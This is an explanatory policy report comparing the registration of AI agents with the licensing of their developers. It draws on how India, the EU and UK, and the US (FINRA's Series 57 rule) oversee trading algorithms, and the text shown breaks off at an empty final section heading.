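# Registering AI systems versus licensing the people who build them

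## What does each model require, and of whom?

Registration and licensing are two long-established ways for governments to oversee activities that can harm the public. Registration puts something on an official list, so that an authority knows it exists and whom to hold responsible for it. Licensing requires a person or company to get permission before starting work. Cars, pesticides, companies, dentists and stock traders are all subject to one or both. Some market authorities require trading firms to list the programs that buy and sell for them, and some require the people who write those programs to pass an exam. Governments now face a similar choice over AI agents, which are AI systems that take a general instruction, plan, and act through tools such as email, code or payments.

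System registration requires that a particular algorithm, model or agent be entered on a list. Developer licensing requires whoever builds or runs such systems to gain admission first and stay in good standing afterwards. The licence may go to a named person (an individual licence) or to a company (a firm licence). The supervisor is the body that admits, inspects and punishes. It may be a public agency, an exchange, or an industry body with disciplinary powers.

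### What goes on the list, and what entry takes

The legal scholar Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, defines registration as a formal requirement that a person, a property or a type of good be known to a government agency before it can lawfully take part in a jurisdiction. Whatever is registered, this definition leaves open how much the agency must learn about it and whether the agency can refuse to register it.

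Entry can involve four kinds of requirement. Notice means telling the supervisor that something exists and how to reach whoever is responsible for it. Disclosure adds facts about what it contains, how it works or what risks it carries. An examination is a set test that the candidate must pass. With prior approval, the supervisor judges the application on its merits and may reject it. These requirements can be combined. For example, a dentist may have to pass an examination to get approval.

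| On the list | Notice | Disclosure | Examination | Prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system or product | Vehicle identification numbers (US) | Chemicals (EU) | Generative AI models (Chinese draft standard, 2024) | Pesticides (US) |
| A person | Registered health workers (Washington State) | Controlling owners of a company (UK) | Securities traders (US) | Dentists (Minnesota) |
| A firm | Limited companies (UK) | Drug manufacturers (US) | None: the staff sit the examinations | Mine operators |

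A notice requirement can be light, as vehicle identification numbers (VINs) show. Carmakers in the United States must send the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, the key to decoding their VINs. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the filing was due 60 days before the first sale, and NHTSA did not routinely send an approval but contacted the carmaker only if something needed correcting. The filing is still mandatory, according to NHTSA's portal, *VIN Requirements (49 CFR Part 565)*.

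Under REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, anyone who makes or imports more than a tonne of a substance a year must disclose its identity, uses and toxicology (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, *AI Model Registries*, 2024). The US goes further for pesticides and requires approval. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Pesticide Registration Manual*, the maker may sell a product only after a scientific assessment of its active ingredients, other constituents and proposed uses. The approval covers one product in one particular form, including its packaging and label.

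Hadfield cites a 2024 Chinese draft standard that would require a generative AI model, the kind that produces text or images, to pass an examination by correctly answering a set percentage of questions from a standard bank.

A scheme's name is a poor guide to where it belongs in the table. Pesticide "registration" is a licence, and the EPA manual uses both words for it. For health workers in Washington State, registration is the least strict of three grades. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Registration, certification, and licensure*, practitioners notify the department of health and take no examination. The Minnesota House of Representatives describes another usage, in which people on the register have met set qualifications and only they may use a protected title, although others may do the same work without it.

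Sellers can exploit confusion between registration and approval. US factories that make medical devices must register each year and list their products with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which warns that doing so does not mean it has approved the factory or the device. Some sellers still display "FDA registration certificates", which the agency does not issue. A public list of AI systems that accepted entries without review would invite the same deception.

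Registration is entry on a list, whatever the requirements for entry. Approval is permission that a supervisor could have refused. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines licensing as formal approval for individuals or businesses before an activity begins. By that definition, US securities traders hold a licence, although the industry calls it a registration. *Series 57*, from the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, FINRA, lists two required examinations, one general and one of 50 questions on trading and record-keeping.

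Whether a registry lists each machine or each owner can matter more than how hard it is to register. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's *How to Register Your Drone*, US operators flying under Part 107, which covers commercial flights, pay $5 for each drone, while hobbyists pay $5 once for all their drones. Both registrations last three years. A commercial operator with forty drones therefore makes forty entries and pays $200, while a hobbyist with forty makes one entry and pays $5. A company with forty AI agents could face the same difference, depending on whether the registry lists each agent or only the company.

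Many real schemes cover more than one thing. Both a pesticide and the plant that makes it must be registered. A securities trader can sit the licensing examination only with the sponsorship of a firm that belongs to the self-regulatory body. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU must enter both themselves and the system in a database. Founding a British company requires a notice about the firm, but that notice also covers people. According to the UK government's guide *Set up a private limited company*, founders pay £100 and confirm who controls the business, for example anyone with more than a quarter of the shares.

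An "AI licence" can therefore apply to a model or to a company. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) distinguishes a licence to deploy a powerful new model widely from a licence to develop one. The deployment licence covers a particular model and works much like pesticide approval. The development licence is a firm licence because it would depend on the company's security against theft and its risk assessments before training begins. A company can also come under special rules without a list or permit. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes rules triggered by a feature of the company, such as its research spending.

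### What a trading algorithm and an AI agent consist of

A trading algorithm is a computer program that sets some or all of the details of an order (whether to buy or sell, how much, when and at what price) and sends the order to market without a person approving each one. Some cut one large order into hundreds of small ones so that the trade moves the price less. Others quote prices to buy and to sell all day and earn the difference. The program may follow fixed rules or a statistical model, and its owner may adjust it often. But it can only place, change or cancel orders, and those orders pass through brokers and exchanges that can block them.

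An AI agent has more parts and more ways to act. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists eight components. Five matter most to anyone drafting a register: the model, the instructions, the tools, the memory, and the controls that set the agent's permissions.

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that answers complaints and issues refunds. The model is a large language model that the shop rents from an AI company. It interprets each complaint and works out what to do. The instructions are a page of ordinary English, with lines like "refund anything under £50 without asking". The tools connect the model to the order database, the email account and the payment system. The memory keeps information from earlier conversations. The permissions determine which records the agent may read and how much money it may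 send.

Each of these can change independently, and different people control them. A manager can rewrite the instructions in a minute. An engineer can connect a new tool or raise the payment limit. The memory grows with every conversation, without anyone deciding to expand it. The AI company can replace the model on its own schedule, and *Recursive Governance* (2026) stresses that this is awkward for the firm relying on it, because an agent that passed every check yesterday may run on a materially different model today, though nobody at the firm has touched it. In this example the shop is the deployer, the firm that puts the agent to work, and it did not build the model.

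Software companies already package agents in a form that a register could use. Anthropic's *Define your agent*, a page of developer documentation, describes an agent as a saved bundle of model, instructions, tools and skills, with an ID and a version history. An authority could list that ID, but it would not cover the limits that the shop sets in its own payment system, which are outside the bundle.

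The rest of an AI system deserves as much attention as the model, which policy discussion tends to focus on. Engineers call the software around the model the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes it as the layer through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps track of its work and produces effects outside itself. Anthropic points out in a discussion of trustworthy agents that a well-trained model can still do damage through a badly configured harness or a tool with too much access. Anthropic sells both models and agent software, so it has an interest in what regulators focus on, but the argument is sound regardless.

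IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, meaning what it can do, from its autonomy, meaning its freedom to decide how to do it. Tools and permissions determine the action-space, while instructions and human involvement determine the autonomy. If two agents use the same model, but one can only read a shop's database and the other can change it, the second can do harm that the first can't. A register that recorded only the model would show them as identical. Recording their tools helps less when the tool is a computer with a web browser, because the agent can then do nearly anything a person at a keyboard can.

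Agents also call on other agents, and in a common arrangement one supervising agent uses several specialist agents as tools. A register would then have to list the supervising agent, each specialist, or the whole arrangement, and no choice is obviously right. *Recursive Governance* adds that an agent's behaviour may depend on other agents that its deployer neither configured nor knows about.

IMDA warns that in complex systems a small modification can cascade into a large effect. Regulators call a modification a material change if it is big enough to trigger new testing, notice or approval, and the threshold differs between regimes. The comparison between agents and trading algorithms is weakest here, because the threshold for a trading algorithm concerns one program that does one kind of thing, while the threshold for an agent has to cover five parts, several owners and an open-ended set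 of actions.

### The case for each model, and three ways to test it

Registering systems lets a supervisor see what is running and who is responsible for it. The supervisor can also stop one system without disrupting the rest of the firm's business, particularly if customers must check the list before dealing with an agent, as Hadfield proposes. The main worry is that entries will go out of date. *Recursive Governance* argues that a fixed inventory entry is the wrong instrument for agents, because their inputs, outputs and test status change as they run. That objection is strong against entries that describe behaviour but much weaker against entries that give a name and an address for legal papers, which stay correct even when the agent's instructions change.

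Developer licensing assigns responsibility to someone a supervisor can train, inspect and bar. The licence stays valid when the software changes, and the risk of losing it gives the holder a reason to take care with every version. But the supervisor learns little about which systems are in use, and suspending a firm stops its harmless systems along with the dangerous one. The OECD also urges restraint with licences in general, because they keep people out of a market before anyone has done anything wrong.

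Three tests can show how the models compare in practice: compliance burden, supervisory workload and incident rates.

Compliance burden is the time and money that people and firms spend following the rules. Fees are usually a small part of it, and growth in the number of filings matters more. Under system registration, a firm files an update for each material change to each system, so a firm with 40 agents that each change materially once a month would file 480 updates a year. A firm licence covers all 40, though getting it may take far longer than any single filing. McKernon and colleagues expect licensing to burden companies and regulators more than a registry does. But they have in mind a registry of only the most powerful models, from a handful of developers, and they warn that frequent or detailed updates could overburden both companies and regulators. If the registry covered thousands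 of agents, it might be more burdensome than licensing.

Supervisory workload, the staff time a scheme demands from the authority, depends heavily on what the scheme requires for entry. The EPA's pesticide office, which judges each product on the evidence, has nine divisions of scientists, regulatory specialists and other staff. The vehicle regulator merely writes to carmakers whose filings contain mistakes. Notices take little staff time to receive, but they are of little use if nobody reads them.

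Incident rates measure how often systems under a scheme go wrong for a given amount of activity. They are the most direct test of whether a scheme protects anyone, and the hardest to apply. A raw count will rise as firms deploy more systems. A register can also raise the count by making failures easier to trace, so a rise in the year after its introduction does not necessarily mean that the systems have got worse.

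## How do financial markets register trading algorithms?

In most cases, an Indian stock exchange must approve a trading algorithm before members of the public can use it, and must issue a code that goes on every order the algorithm sends. This is close to system registration with prior approval. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, a firm notifies the regulator that it trades by algorithm and keeps its own records of which algorithms it runs. Beyond that, regulators there rely mostly on the firm's internal controls.

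### India: one strategy's route to market

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, issued broad guidelines on algorithmic trading in 2012. Institutions such as funds could already trade by algorithm, but retail investors (members of the public) increasingly wanted to do the same. They connect to the market through their broker's API, which lets one program send instructions to another. SEBI's circular *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (4 February 2025) sets the rules for this kind of trading.

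A small software company might want to offer customers of Indian brokers an algorithm that buys a share when its price rises above its 50-day average and sells when it falls below. India's market regulator, SEBI, does not regulate such companies as algorithm providers, but brokers may deal only with providers that an exchange has admitted to its panel, a step called empanelment. The exchanges set the criteria. One criterion, according to the National Stock Exchange's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025), is that the provider must declare any cyber or other technical incident from the previous three years. The provider makes this declaration on its own letterhead, and no auditor has to confirm it. The broker must then carry out its own checks on the provider.

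The broker must obtain a separate permission for the strategy from the exchange. SEBI requires exchanges to have a standard procedure for testing algorithms and to publish how long registration takes. Some types, such as algorithms that only carry out an order efficiently, can use a faster track.

After registration, every order from the strategy must carry an identifier issued by the exchange. On the NSE, an order also carries a 13-digit code for the route it took. Under NSE's *Corrigendum to "Safer participation of Retail investors in Algorithmic trading"* (2025), the code for an order from a client's API is twelve 4s followed by 0, 2 or 4, and any of these final digits marks the order as algorithmic. This code cannot distinguish the 50-day strategy from any other, so NSE has reminded brokers that they must also attach the algorithm's identifier.

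The strategy runs on the broker's servers rather than the software company's, so its orders pass through the broker's risk checks before reaching the market. NSE does not let algorithms place market orders, which trade at whatever price is available. It also requires brokers and providers to join regular mock trading sessions. If the strategy causes problems, the exchange can use a kill switch to stop orders with that identifier while the broker's other customers keep trading. An exchange without a list of identifiers would have to cut off the whole broker or first search for the strategy responsible.

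Suppose the software company finds that a 40-day average works better. SEBI requires the broker to seek the exchange's approval for any modification to an approved algorithm. But under the same circular, exchanges must specify when an algorithm needs re-approval, so some changes may not need approval in practice.

SEBI holds the broker responsible if something goes wrong for the investor. It treats the broker as the principal and the software company as its agent, and makes the broker solely responsible for handling investors' complaints about algorithmic trading.

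### The ten-order threshold and the black box

Some retail investors write their own algorithms. SEBI calls them "tech-savvy" and requires them to register an algorithm, through their broker, only if it exceeds a set number of orders per second. SEBI left the number to a forum of brokers working with the exchanges, and it is now ten. The investor may share a registered algorithm only with a spouse, dependent children and dependent parents.

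The threshold of ten orders a second is generous, since it would let one unregistered algorithm send 225,000 orders over the NSE's trading day of six and a quarter hours. It also ignores the size of orders, so an algorithm that mistakenly sends a single enormous order stays well below it. The NSE still treats every order from a client's API as algorithmic and requires a standard tag on those from clients within the limit. The tag shows that a program sent the order, but not which program.

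SEBI also classifies algorithms by whether the user can see how they work. A white-box algorithm's logic is disclosed, and the user could replicate it. The 50-day strategy qualifies if the company tells its customers the rule. With a black-box algorithm, the user cannot see or reproduce the reasoning behind the trades. The provider of a black box must register with SEBI as a Research Analyst, a category for publishers of investment research. It must also keep a detailed research report on each algorithm and confirm to the exchange that it has done so.

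Changing a black box requires more, because any change in its logic makes it a new algorithm that needs a new registration and a new research report. On a strict reading, a provider that retrained a machine-learning strategy every week would need 52 registrations a year. NSE also requires algorithms to run on the broker's servers, and concludes from this that one provider cannot host black boxes for several outside analysts. Each analyst who wants to offer one must therefore become a provider too.

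### A delayed start, and what has happened since

SEBI planned to start the scheme on 1 August 2025, but the scheme did not cover every broker until 1 April 2026. The delay began with the detailed standards. SEBI wanted the brokers' forum to finish them by 1 April 2025, but NSE released them on 5 May, according to Finsec Law Advisors' *NSE Releases Implementation Standards for Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading*. The exchanges published their operating instructions on 22 July, ten days before the planned start. SEBI moved the start to 1 October, and the exchanges revised the instructions again in the second half of September.

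By then most brokers were asking for more time to change their systems. In a circular of 30 September, SEBI (2025) let those that were ready go live the next day and set three deadlines for the others:

| Deadline | What a broker had to do |
|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | Apply to register its retail algorithm product and at least one strategy |
| 30 November 2025 | Complete registration of its products and a few strategies |
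| 3 January 2026 | Take part in at least one mock trading session with the full system |

A broker that missed these deadlines could not take on new retail clients for API-based algorithmic trading from 5 January.

NSE is still adding algorithm providers. It announced the provisional empanelment of Neutrino Trading (NSE, *Algo Provider*, 2025) and, eight months later, of Futures Unchained (NSE, *Algo Provider*, 2026). Both offer white-box algorithms.

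The exemption for people who write their own algorithms has already caused trouble. In November 2026 NSE warned brokers and providers not to pass off ordinary investors as tech-savvy, as Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reported. Tech-savvy clients run their algorithms on their own machines, from a fixed internet address, instead of on the broker's servers. They must also sign an undertaking that gives up the exchange's complaints process for losses caused by their algorithm's logic. An ordinary customer wrongly labelled tech-savvy would therefore lose the protection of both the broker's servers and the complaints process. A broker that fails to obtain the undertaking may have to pay ₹5,000 per client, up to ₹100,000 (a little over $1,000). It would reach that maximum at 20 clients, so it would pay no more for 2,000 missing undertakings than for 20.

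SEBI has also been working on separate guidelines for AI in the capital markets. They would put clear responsibility on the entities SEBI regulates, according to Business Standard's *Sebi to overhaul SME framework, tighten accountability for AI, ML tools* (2026). SEBI was still preparing them in late November, when Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026) appeared.

### Europe: notice to the regulator, records in the firm

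The EU's rules come from MiFID II, the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, which has applied since January 2018. A technical standard, RTS 6, sets out the detailed requirements for the systems and controls of firms that trade by algorithm. The UK kept its own version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, that version works alongside the handbook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's market regulator. In 2025, the FCA reviewed the algorithmic controls of ten trading firms (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, 2025).

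Under Article 17 of MiFID II, a firm that engages in algorithmic trading must notify its home regulator and the regulator of each trading venue where it trades this way as a member. The notice covers the activity as a whole, so it is the same however many algorithms the firm runs. The regulator may then ask, regularly or as needed, for a description of the firm's strategies, the limits on its systems, its main controls and its testing. Article 17 does not mention source code. The US derivatives regulator proposed opening source code to inspection but later withdrew the plan.

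A Dutch investment firm that adopted the 50-day strategy would choose its own code for the algorithm and would not have to apply for approval of the strategy. The EU's rules on transaction reports require this code to be unique to each set of program code or trading strategy, and to stay unique over time. When the firm reports a trade to its regulator, it enters either a person's identifier or the algorithm's code in each of two fields, one for who made the investment decision and one for who was responsible for carrying it out. The order records that trading venues keep have the same two fields. A 2013 German law had already required firms to label algorithmic orders.

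These codes let a regulator group all the trades that one algorithm made, but the regulator has to ask the firm what the algorithm does. The UK is keeping the two fields as it rewrites its reporting rules. The new regime takes effect on 3 April 2028 and will give trading venues a code for decisions made by an unnamed human, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes policy statement in relation to transaction reporting* (2026).

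RTS 6 requires a firm to know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, was responsible for each order it sent. For every material change to its trading software, the firm must also record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. A firm needs an inventory of its algorithms and their versions to meet these duties, so Europe in effect has a register of trading algorithms split among hundreds of firms.

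RTS 6 also requires a conformance test, which checks that an algorithm works properly with the systems of the trading venue, or of the broker that gives access to it. The firm must also run a stress test to check that its systems can handle twice their highest volume of the past six months. If the peak was 10,000 messages a second, the firm must show that it can handle 20,000.

Each year the firm must review its algorithms and strategies, its governance, its plans for operating in an emergency, and its overall compliance with Article 17, and write a validation report. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, expects firms to go through RTS 6 article by article and state whether they comply with each. The risk management staff are responsible for this self-assessment, internal auditors review it if the firm has any, and senior management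 must approve it. Firms have an interest in finding themselves compliant, so the value of the assessment depends largely on whether regulators read the reports closely.

The firm must also have a kill switch that can immediately cancel its unexecuted orders. A companion standard, RTS 7, requires trading venues to have one too.

Day to day, more of the protection comes from pre-trade controls, which are automatic limits that block an order before it reaches the market, whichever algorithm sent it. RTS 6 lists five kinds, which limit how far an order's price may stray from the market, how large an order may be in value and in volume, how many messages the firm may send, and how often an algorithm may repeat the same trade. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) distinguishes hard blocks, which traders cannot override, from soft blocks, which are warnings they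 can override. Hard blocks are compulsory. When a firm slices a large order into small ones, ESMA expects it to apply the limits to the whole order as well as to each slice, because an oversized order could otherwise pass if each slice were within the limits.

These limits work even if nobody knows which algorithms are running. The closest equivalent for the online shop's refund agent is the cap in the payment system, which applies whatever model or instructions produced the request. ESMA wrote its guidance after a 2024 joint exercise with national regulators, which followed a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022. Most firms had pre-trade controls, but their practices differed and were not always robust.

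### What counts as an algorithm, and what counts as a change

ESMA's briefing, published on 26 February 2026, shows what a register has to define before anyone can fill it in, though it does not bind firms or national regulators. ESMA describes an algorithm as a "computerised set of instructions or rules" that sets at least one feature of an order, such as price, timing or quantity, without a human doing so. This definition excludes a program that only chooses which exchange to send an order to, but covers one that also splits the order into pieces. A program is still covered if a trader approves every order with a click, because the program has chosen the price or the quantity.

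ESMA defines a strategy as the decision logic, spread over one or more algorithms, that pursues a defined trading objective. The resulting trading behaviour must be observable, testable and distinguishable from that of other strategies. ESMA wrote the definition because MiFID II and RTS 6 use the word "strategy" without defining it, and firms have counted their strategies in incompatible ways. Some treat their trading across many instruments and venues as one strategy, while others claim to have thousands. If two similar firms report 4 strategies and 4,000, a supervisor learns nothing from the totals. The same problem is likely to arise in counting AI agents that call on other agents.

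Firms must test again after a material change. ESMA's definition covers every modification that could affect how an algorithm, system or strategy behaves, how risky it is or how well it complies with the rules. This is very broad, because the change only has to be capable of such an effect. The list of changes after which ESMA advises firms to consider retesting includes:

- new rules for deciding price, timing or quantity
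- use of the algorithm in a new market or for a new type of asset
- different risk limits or alert thresholds
- replacement of an outside supplier or data feed
- retraining of a machine-learning component

Moving from a 50-day to a 40-day average would fall under the first item. Replacing the company that supplies the share prices would fall under the fourth, even if nobody changed the algorithm. The situation is similar when an AI company updates the model used by another firm's agent.

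ESMA presents the list as good practice, however, and the firm first judges whether a change is material. If the firm decides that it is, it must record the time, approve the change and test again, but it does not have to wait for an exchange or a regulator.

ESMA also warns that small adjustments can add up. A firm might shorten the average by one day each month and reasonably regard every step as trivial. After ten months the algorithm would use a 40-day average that nobody had tested. ESMA expects firms to manage this risk but sets no numerical limit on the total change. It repeats the warning for AI, which is normally recalibrated often. MiFID II and RTS 6 do not mention AI, so ESMA asks regulators to check whether firms address it in their annual self-assessments. Firms must also be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

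According to ESMA, an investment firm that buys or rents an algorithm remains fully and solely responsible for complying with the rules, even if the supplier is outside the EU and has no authorisation there. The firm must understand the algorithm well enough to oversee it, have access to test documents and records, and be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. A broker that lets clients send orders straight to an exchange through its systems must also make sure those clients comply.

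### Where each list sits, and where India registers providers

The two regimes ask many of the same questions about an algorithm but give the answers to different people.

| | India, retail algorithms | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of the list | The exchange | The firm |
| Before first use | The exchange's permission for each algorithm, except self-written ones below the threshold | The firm's own testing and approval |
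| What the regulator or exchange receives | An application for each algorithm | Notice that the firm trades by algorithm, and more on request |
| Identifier | Issued by the exchange, on every order | Assigned by the firm, in order records and transaction reports |
| After a change | The exchange's approval, or a new registration if a black box's logic changes | Retesting, approval and a record inside the firm if the change is material |
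| Supplier of the algorithm | Empanelled by the exchange, and registered with SEBI if it supplies black boxes | No separate entry, because the firm that uses the algorithm answers for it |

Some of the difference between India's 2025 framework and RTS 6 may reflect who uses the algorithms, rather than a disagreement about how to control software. India's framework protects members of the public who buy strategies they may not understand, while RTS 6 mainly governs professional firms that can afford testing and compliance staff.

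India's approach gives the exchange a central list that it can act on, but it requires an application for every algorithm and a wait for every change. In Europe, firms can change their algorithms as quickly as their own testing allows. But because each firm assigns its own codes, a regulator has to ask every firm to find out how many rent the same faulty algorithm.

India registers trading algorithms and, in effect, also licenses the firms that provide them. Empanelment works as a licence for firms, since a provider that no exchange has admitted cannot offer its algorithms through brokers, however harmless they are. Providers of black-box algorithms must also register as Research Analysts, which makes them answer directly to SEBI. SEBI adds this check on the provider because users cannot judge a black box by its rule, as they can a white box. A trading agent built on a large language model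 would probably count as a black box, since its users could not see or replicate its reasoning. Its provider would then have to register both itself and the agent, and register the agent again whenever its logic changed.

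## How do financial markets register the people who build trading algorithms?

The United States licenses the people who build trading algorithms. At a brokerage firm there, the person mainly responsible for an algorithm must register as a Securities Trader, pass two exams and complete training every year. Once registered, that person can build or change any number of algorithms without asking a regulator's permission. In India, by contrast, stock exchanges approve each algorithm, and firms in Europe keep their own inventories of algorithms.

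### How the rule came about

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, wanted to treat programmers more like traders. According to its *Regulatory Notice 15-06* (2015), an employee who traded shares for a firm had to register, but a programmer whose software did the same trading might not have to. FINRA suspected that some of these programmers did not know the securities rules, and that some did not think they needed to.

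FINRA received six letters about the proposal, revised it and sent it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator that must approve its rules. The SEC approved the revised proposal on 7 April 2016. The rule took effect on 30 January 2017, according to Mondaq's *FINRA to Expand Registration Requirements for Developers of Algorithmic Trading Strategies*.

FINRA's *1220. Registration Categories* requires people associated with a member firm, who are mostly its employees, to register if they have primary responsibility for designing, developing or significantly changing an algorithmic trading strategy. Those who supervise or direct that work day to day must register too. The strategy must involve shares or convertible debt (bonds that the holder can exchange for shares), so the rule doesn't cover a developer whose algorithm trades only government bonds. None of FINRA's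 *Notices* for 2026, up to 30 November, announces a change to who must register.

FINRA defines an algorithmic trading strategy as any automated system that creates or routes orders or related messages, such as cancellations. A system that only sends a whole order to a trading venue does not count, but one that splits the order into pieces does. FINRA's filing in the Federal Register (2016) gives nine examples, including a strategy that generates orders from moving reference prices. The strategy from the previous section, which buys a share when its price rises above its 50-day average, would fit that description.

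The filing excludes systems in which a person intervenes materially before the order goes out. The FIA Principal Traders Group, a trade association for trading firms, objected that partly automated systems can cause the same problems. FINRA replied that it would start with the narrower scope and reconsider once it had some experience. ESMA's definition is wider, because a trader's approval of each order does not exempt the program.

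### Who has to register

Dozens of people may work on one algorithm, so much depends on the word "primarily". FINRA wants at least one registered person who understands both the trading strategy and the code well enough to judge whether the finished product will comply with the rules. It leaves each firm to work out who that is. In its approval order, the SEC (2016) went through the likely arrangements:

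| Case | Who registers | Who does not |
|---|---|---|
| One person designs the strategy, writes the code and directs later changes | That person | Anyone else |
| A head trader decides on a strategy, and a lead developer runs the team that codes it | The head trader and the lead developer | Team members who neither lead the work nor supervise others |
| A junior developer writes code on that team | The lead developer, as above | The junior developer |
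| The firm buys a finished algorithm and does not significantly modify it | The employee who monitors its performance | The outside developer |
| The firm hires an outsider to build an algorithm to its own specification | The employee who directs the outsider | The outside developer |

With the 50-day strategy, the head trader would be the person who chose the rule, and the lead developer would be the person who turned it into a program. Both register because each has only part of the information needed for a compliance check. FINRA expects their competence to influence the people working under them. But junior developers may write most of the code, so this works only if the lead developer checks their work.

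When a firm buys an algorithm from outside, no one has to register for its design, but the SEC's order still requires a registered person to monitor it. Employees who can make significant modifications to the algorithm themselves must also register. The table of examples in National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule Amendment Requiring Registration* lists this case as requiring no registration, which is correct only for the design.

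When several people, such as sales staff and research analysts, help to shape a new strategy, FINRA does not expect all of them to take an exam if the firm designates one registered person to define what the strategy must do. Staff who only connect the algorithm to the firm's other systems are also exempt.

Every registered developer needs a registered supervisor, which worried firms whose technology managers had never taken a securities examination. FINRA lets the firm choose a supervisor from the trading side, outside the developer's usual reporting line. The chief technology officer can therefore stay unregistered, as long as he or she does not direct the developer's daily work. But the supervisor responsible for compliance may then be a trader who cannot read the developer's code.

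FINRA has no separate registration rule for AI agents and intends its existing rules to apply whatever the technology. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 article by FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, Greg Ruppert, describes brokerage firms beginning to explore agents that write software and agents that devise and execute trades, but creates no new requirements. An agent that sends share orders without material human intervention would probably meet the definition of an algorithmic trading strategy. The brokerage employee who designed the agent would then probably have to register, but the company that made the underlying model would not have to register anyone, since its staff do not work for the brokerage firm. Coding agents fit the existing cases more easily, because a lead developer directing them is in much the same position as one directing junior programmers.

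### What counts as a significant modification

The SEC order adopts FINRA's definition of a significant modification, which is generally any change to the algorithm's code that affects the logic and functioning of the trading strategy. Changing a benchmark that the strategy uses, such as a share index, generally qualifies, but changing the data feed or its supplier generally does not.

The distinction makes sense if the new feed carries the same information as the old one, but a careless switch can still do damage. If the old feed quoted prices in pounds and the new one quotes them in pence, today's price will look a hundred times higher than the 50-day average, and the algorithm will buy even though its code has not changed. Separate FINRA guidance addresses this risk by advising firms to track even smaller changes to code, review the test results and have someone approve them. ESMA lists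 a new data feed among the changes after which firms should consider retesting.

The definition also depends on changes to code, which suits programs with fixed rules better than programs that learn. A machine-learning strategy can trade differently after retraining even if nobody has edited its code. The 2016 documents leave unclear whether retraining counts as a change.

Significantly modifying a trading algorithm in the United States triggers much lighter requirements than changing a registered algorithm in India. The US firm must make sure that the person primarily responsible for the modification, or the person supervising it, is a registered Securities Trader, but it does not have to notify FINRA or wait for approval.

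### Why educate the designers?

FINRA's argument is that designers who know the law will build systems that obey it. The conduct it hoped to reduce included:

- failure to check that orders were accurate
- excessive volumes of messages to the market
- wash sales, in which the same party is on both sides of a trade, so that nothing really changes hands
- failure to follow the rules on short sales
- inadequate risk controls

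A programmer who doesn't know the short-sale rules could break them even if the code has no errors. A short sale is a sale of shares that the seller does not own and must borrow. Before selling short, a US firm generally has to mark the order as "short" and find shares it can borrow, a step called a locate. The 50-day strategy sells when the price falls below the average. If the firm holds none of the shares at that moment, the sale is short, and code that skips these steps could break the law every time. FINRA likewise says in its filing that an algorithm that never malfunctions can still violate securities law if nobody built the right constraints into it.

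The other argument for registration is accountability. Before the rule, developers could claim that the firm's legal obligations were not their concern. Registration removes that excuse and lets FINRA discipline a registered developer over an algorithm that breaks the rules, according to the National Law Review summary. This may matter more than the examination, because developers can forget what they studied but are less likely to forget that FINRA can end their careers in the industry.

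Susquehanna International Group, a large trading firm, objected most sharply. It argued that registration would discourage good developers from working for FINRA members, leaving less able people to write the algorithms and making markets less stable. It considered robust controls in the trading systems the most effective protection, and suggested training developers without registering them or having registered colleagues chaperone them. FINRA agreed that controls were critical but called education "a separate and equally important consideration", and did not accept in-house training as a substitute for registration.

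Neither side offered much evidence. FINRA had seen algorithms break the rules, but it did not report how often the cause was a developer's ignorance rather than haste, poor testing or deliberate misconduct. Education would help only when ignorance was the cause. FINRA claimed only that better education could reduce or prevent the problems "in part", and the SEC only that it "may" reduce them. The studies discussed later address whether examinations reduce misconduct in practice.

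Tom Lin, a law professor at Temple University, suggested that registration should focus more on firms, so that those with the greatest potential effect on the market would have to register. He also wanted new rules to begin as pilots or carry an expiry date because the technology was changing so fast. FINRA rejected both ideas, answering that everyone in a registration category should be properly qualified and that regular reviews would keep the examination up to date.

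### What the developers have to learn

Developers take the same specialist exam as traders, the Series 57. It is a multiple-choice test that lasts an hour and 45 minutes, and 41 of its 50 scored questions are about trading.

The syllabus, FINRA's *Securities Trader Qualification Examination (Series 57) Content Outline* (2024), covers much of the conduct that prompted the rule. Candidates need to know about pre-trade risk controls, how to mark short sales, when to locate shares, and spoofing, which is placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. Much of the rest, such as the role of the floor broker and the disclosure rules for penny stocks, has little to do with most algorithms. The outline never uses the word "algorithm" and does not cover software testing or how to introduce a change safely.

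FINRA holds developers to the same standard as traders, so a person can pass the examination without knowing how to stop a faulty program. FINRA considered creating a new examination for developers but decided against it. It also refused a request from the FIA Principal Traders Group to accept a wider range of existing examinations.

A change that FINRA (2026) filed with the SEC in June shortens the wait to retake a failed exam from 19 January 2027. The wait falls from 30 days to 15 after a first or second failure, and from 180 days to 60 after a third failure within two years.

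Continuing education, by contrast, has become more frequent. When FINRA proposed the rule, registered people had to complete its course every three years. They must now complete it every year for each registration they hold (FINRA, *Reminder on Completing Continuing Education Requirements*, 2026), and their firms must also run a training programme. In June 2026 FINRA's board approved a proposal to address the workload for people with several registrations, but the proposal still had to go to the SEC (FINRA, 2026). A yearly course can keep a developer's knowledge current, but FINRA learns only that the developer completed it, and nothing about the algorithms he or she changed during the year.

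### What the rule leaves out

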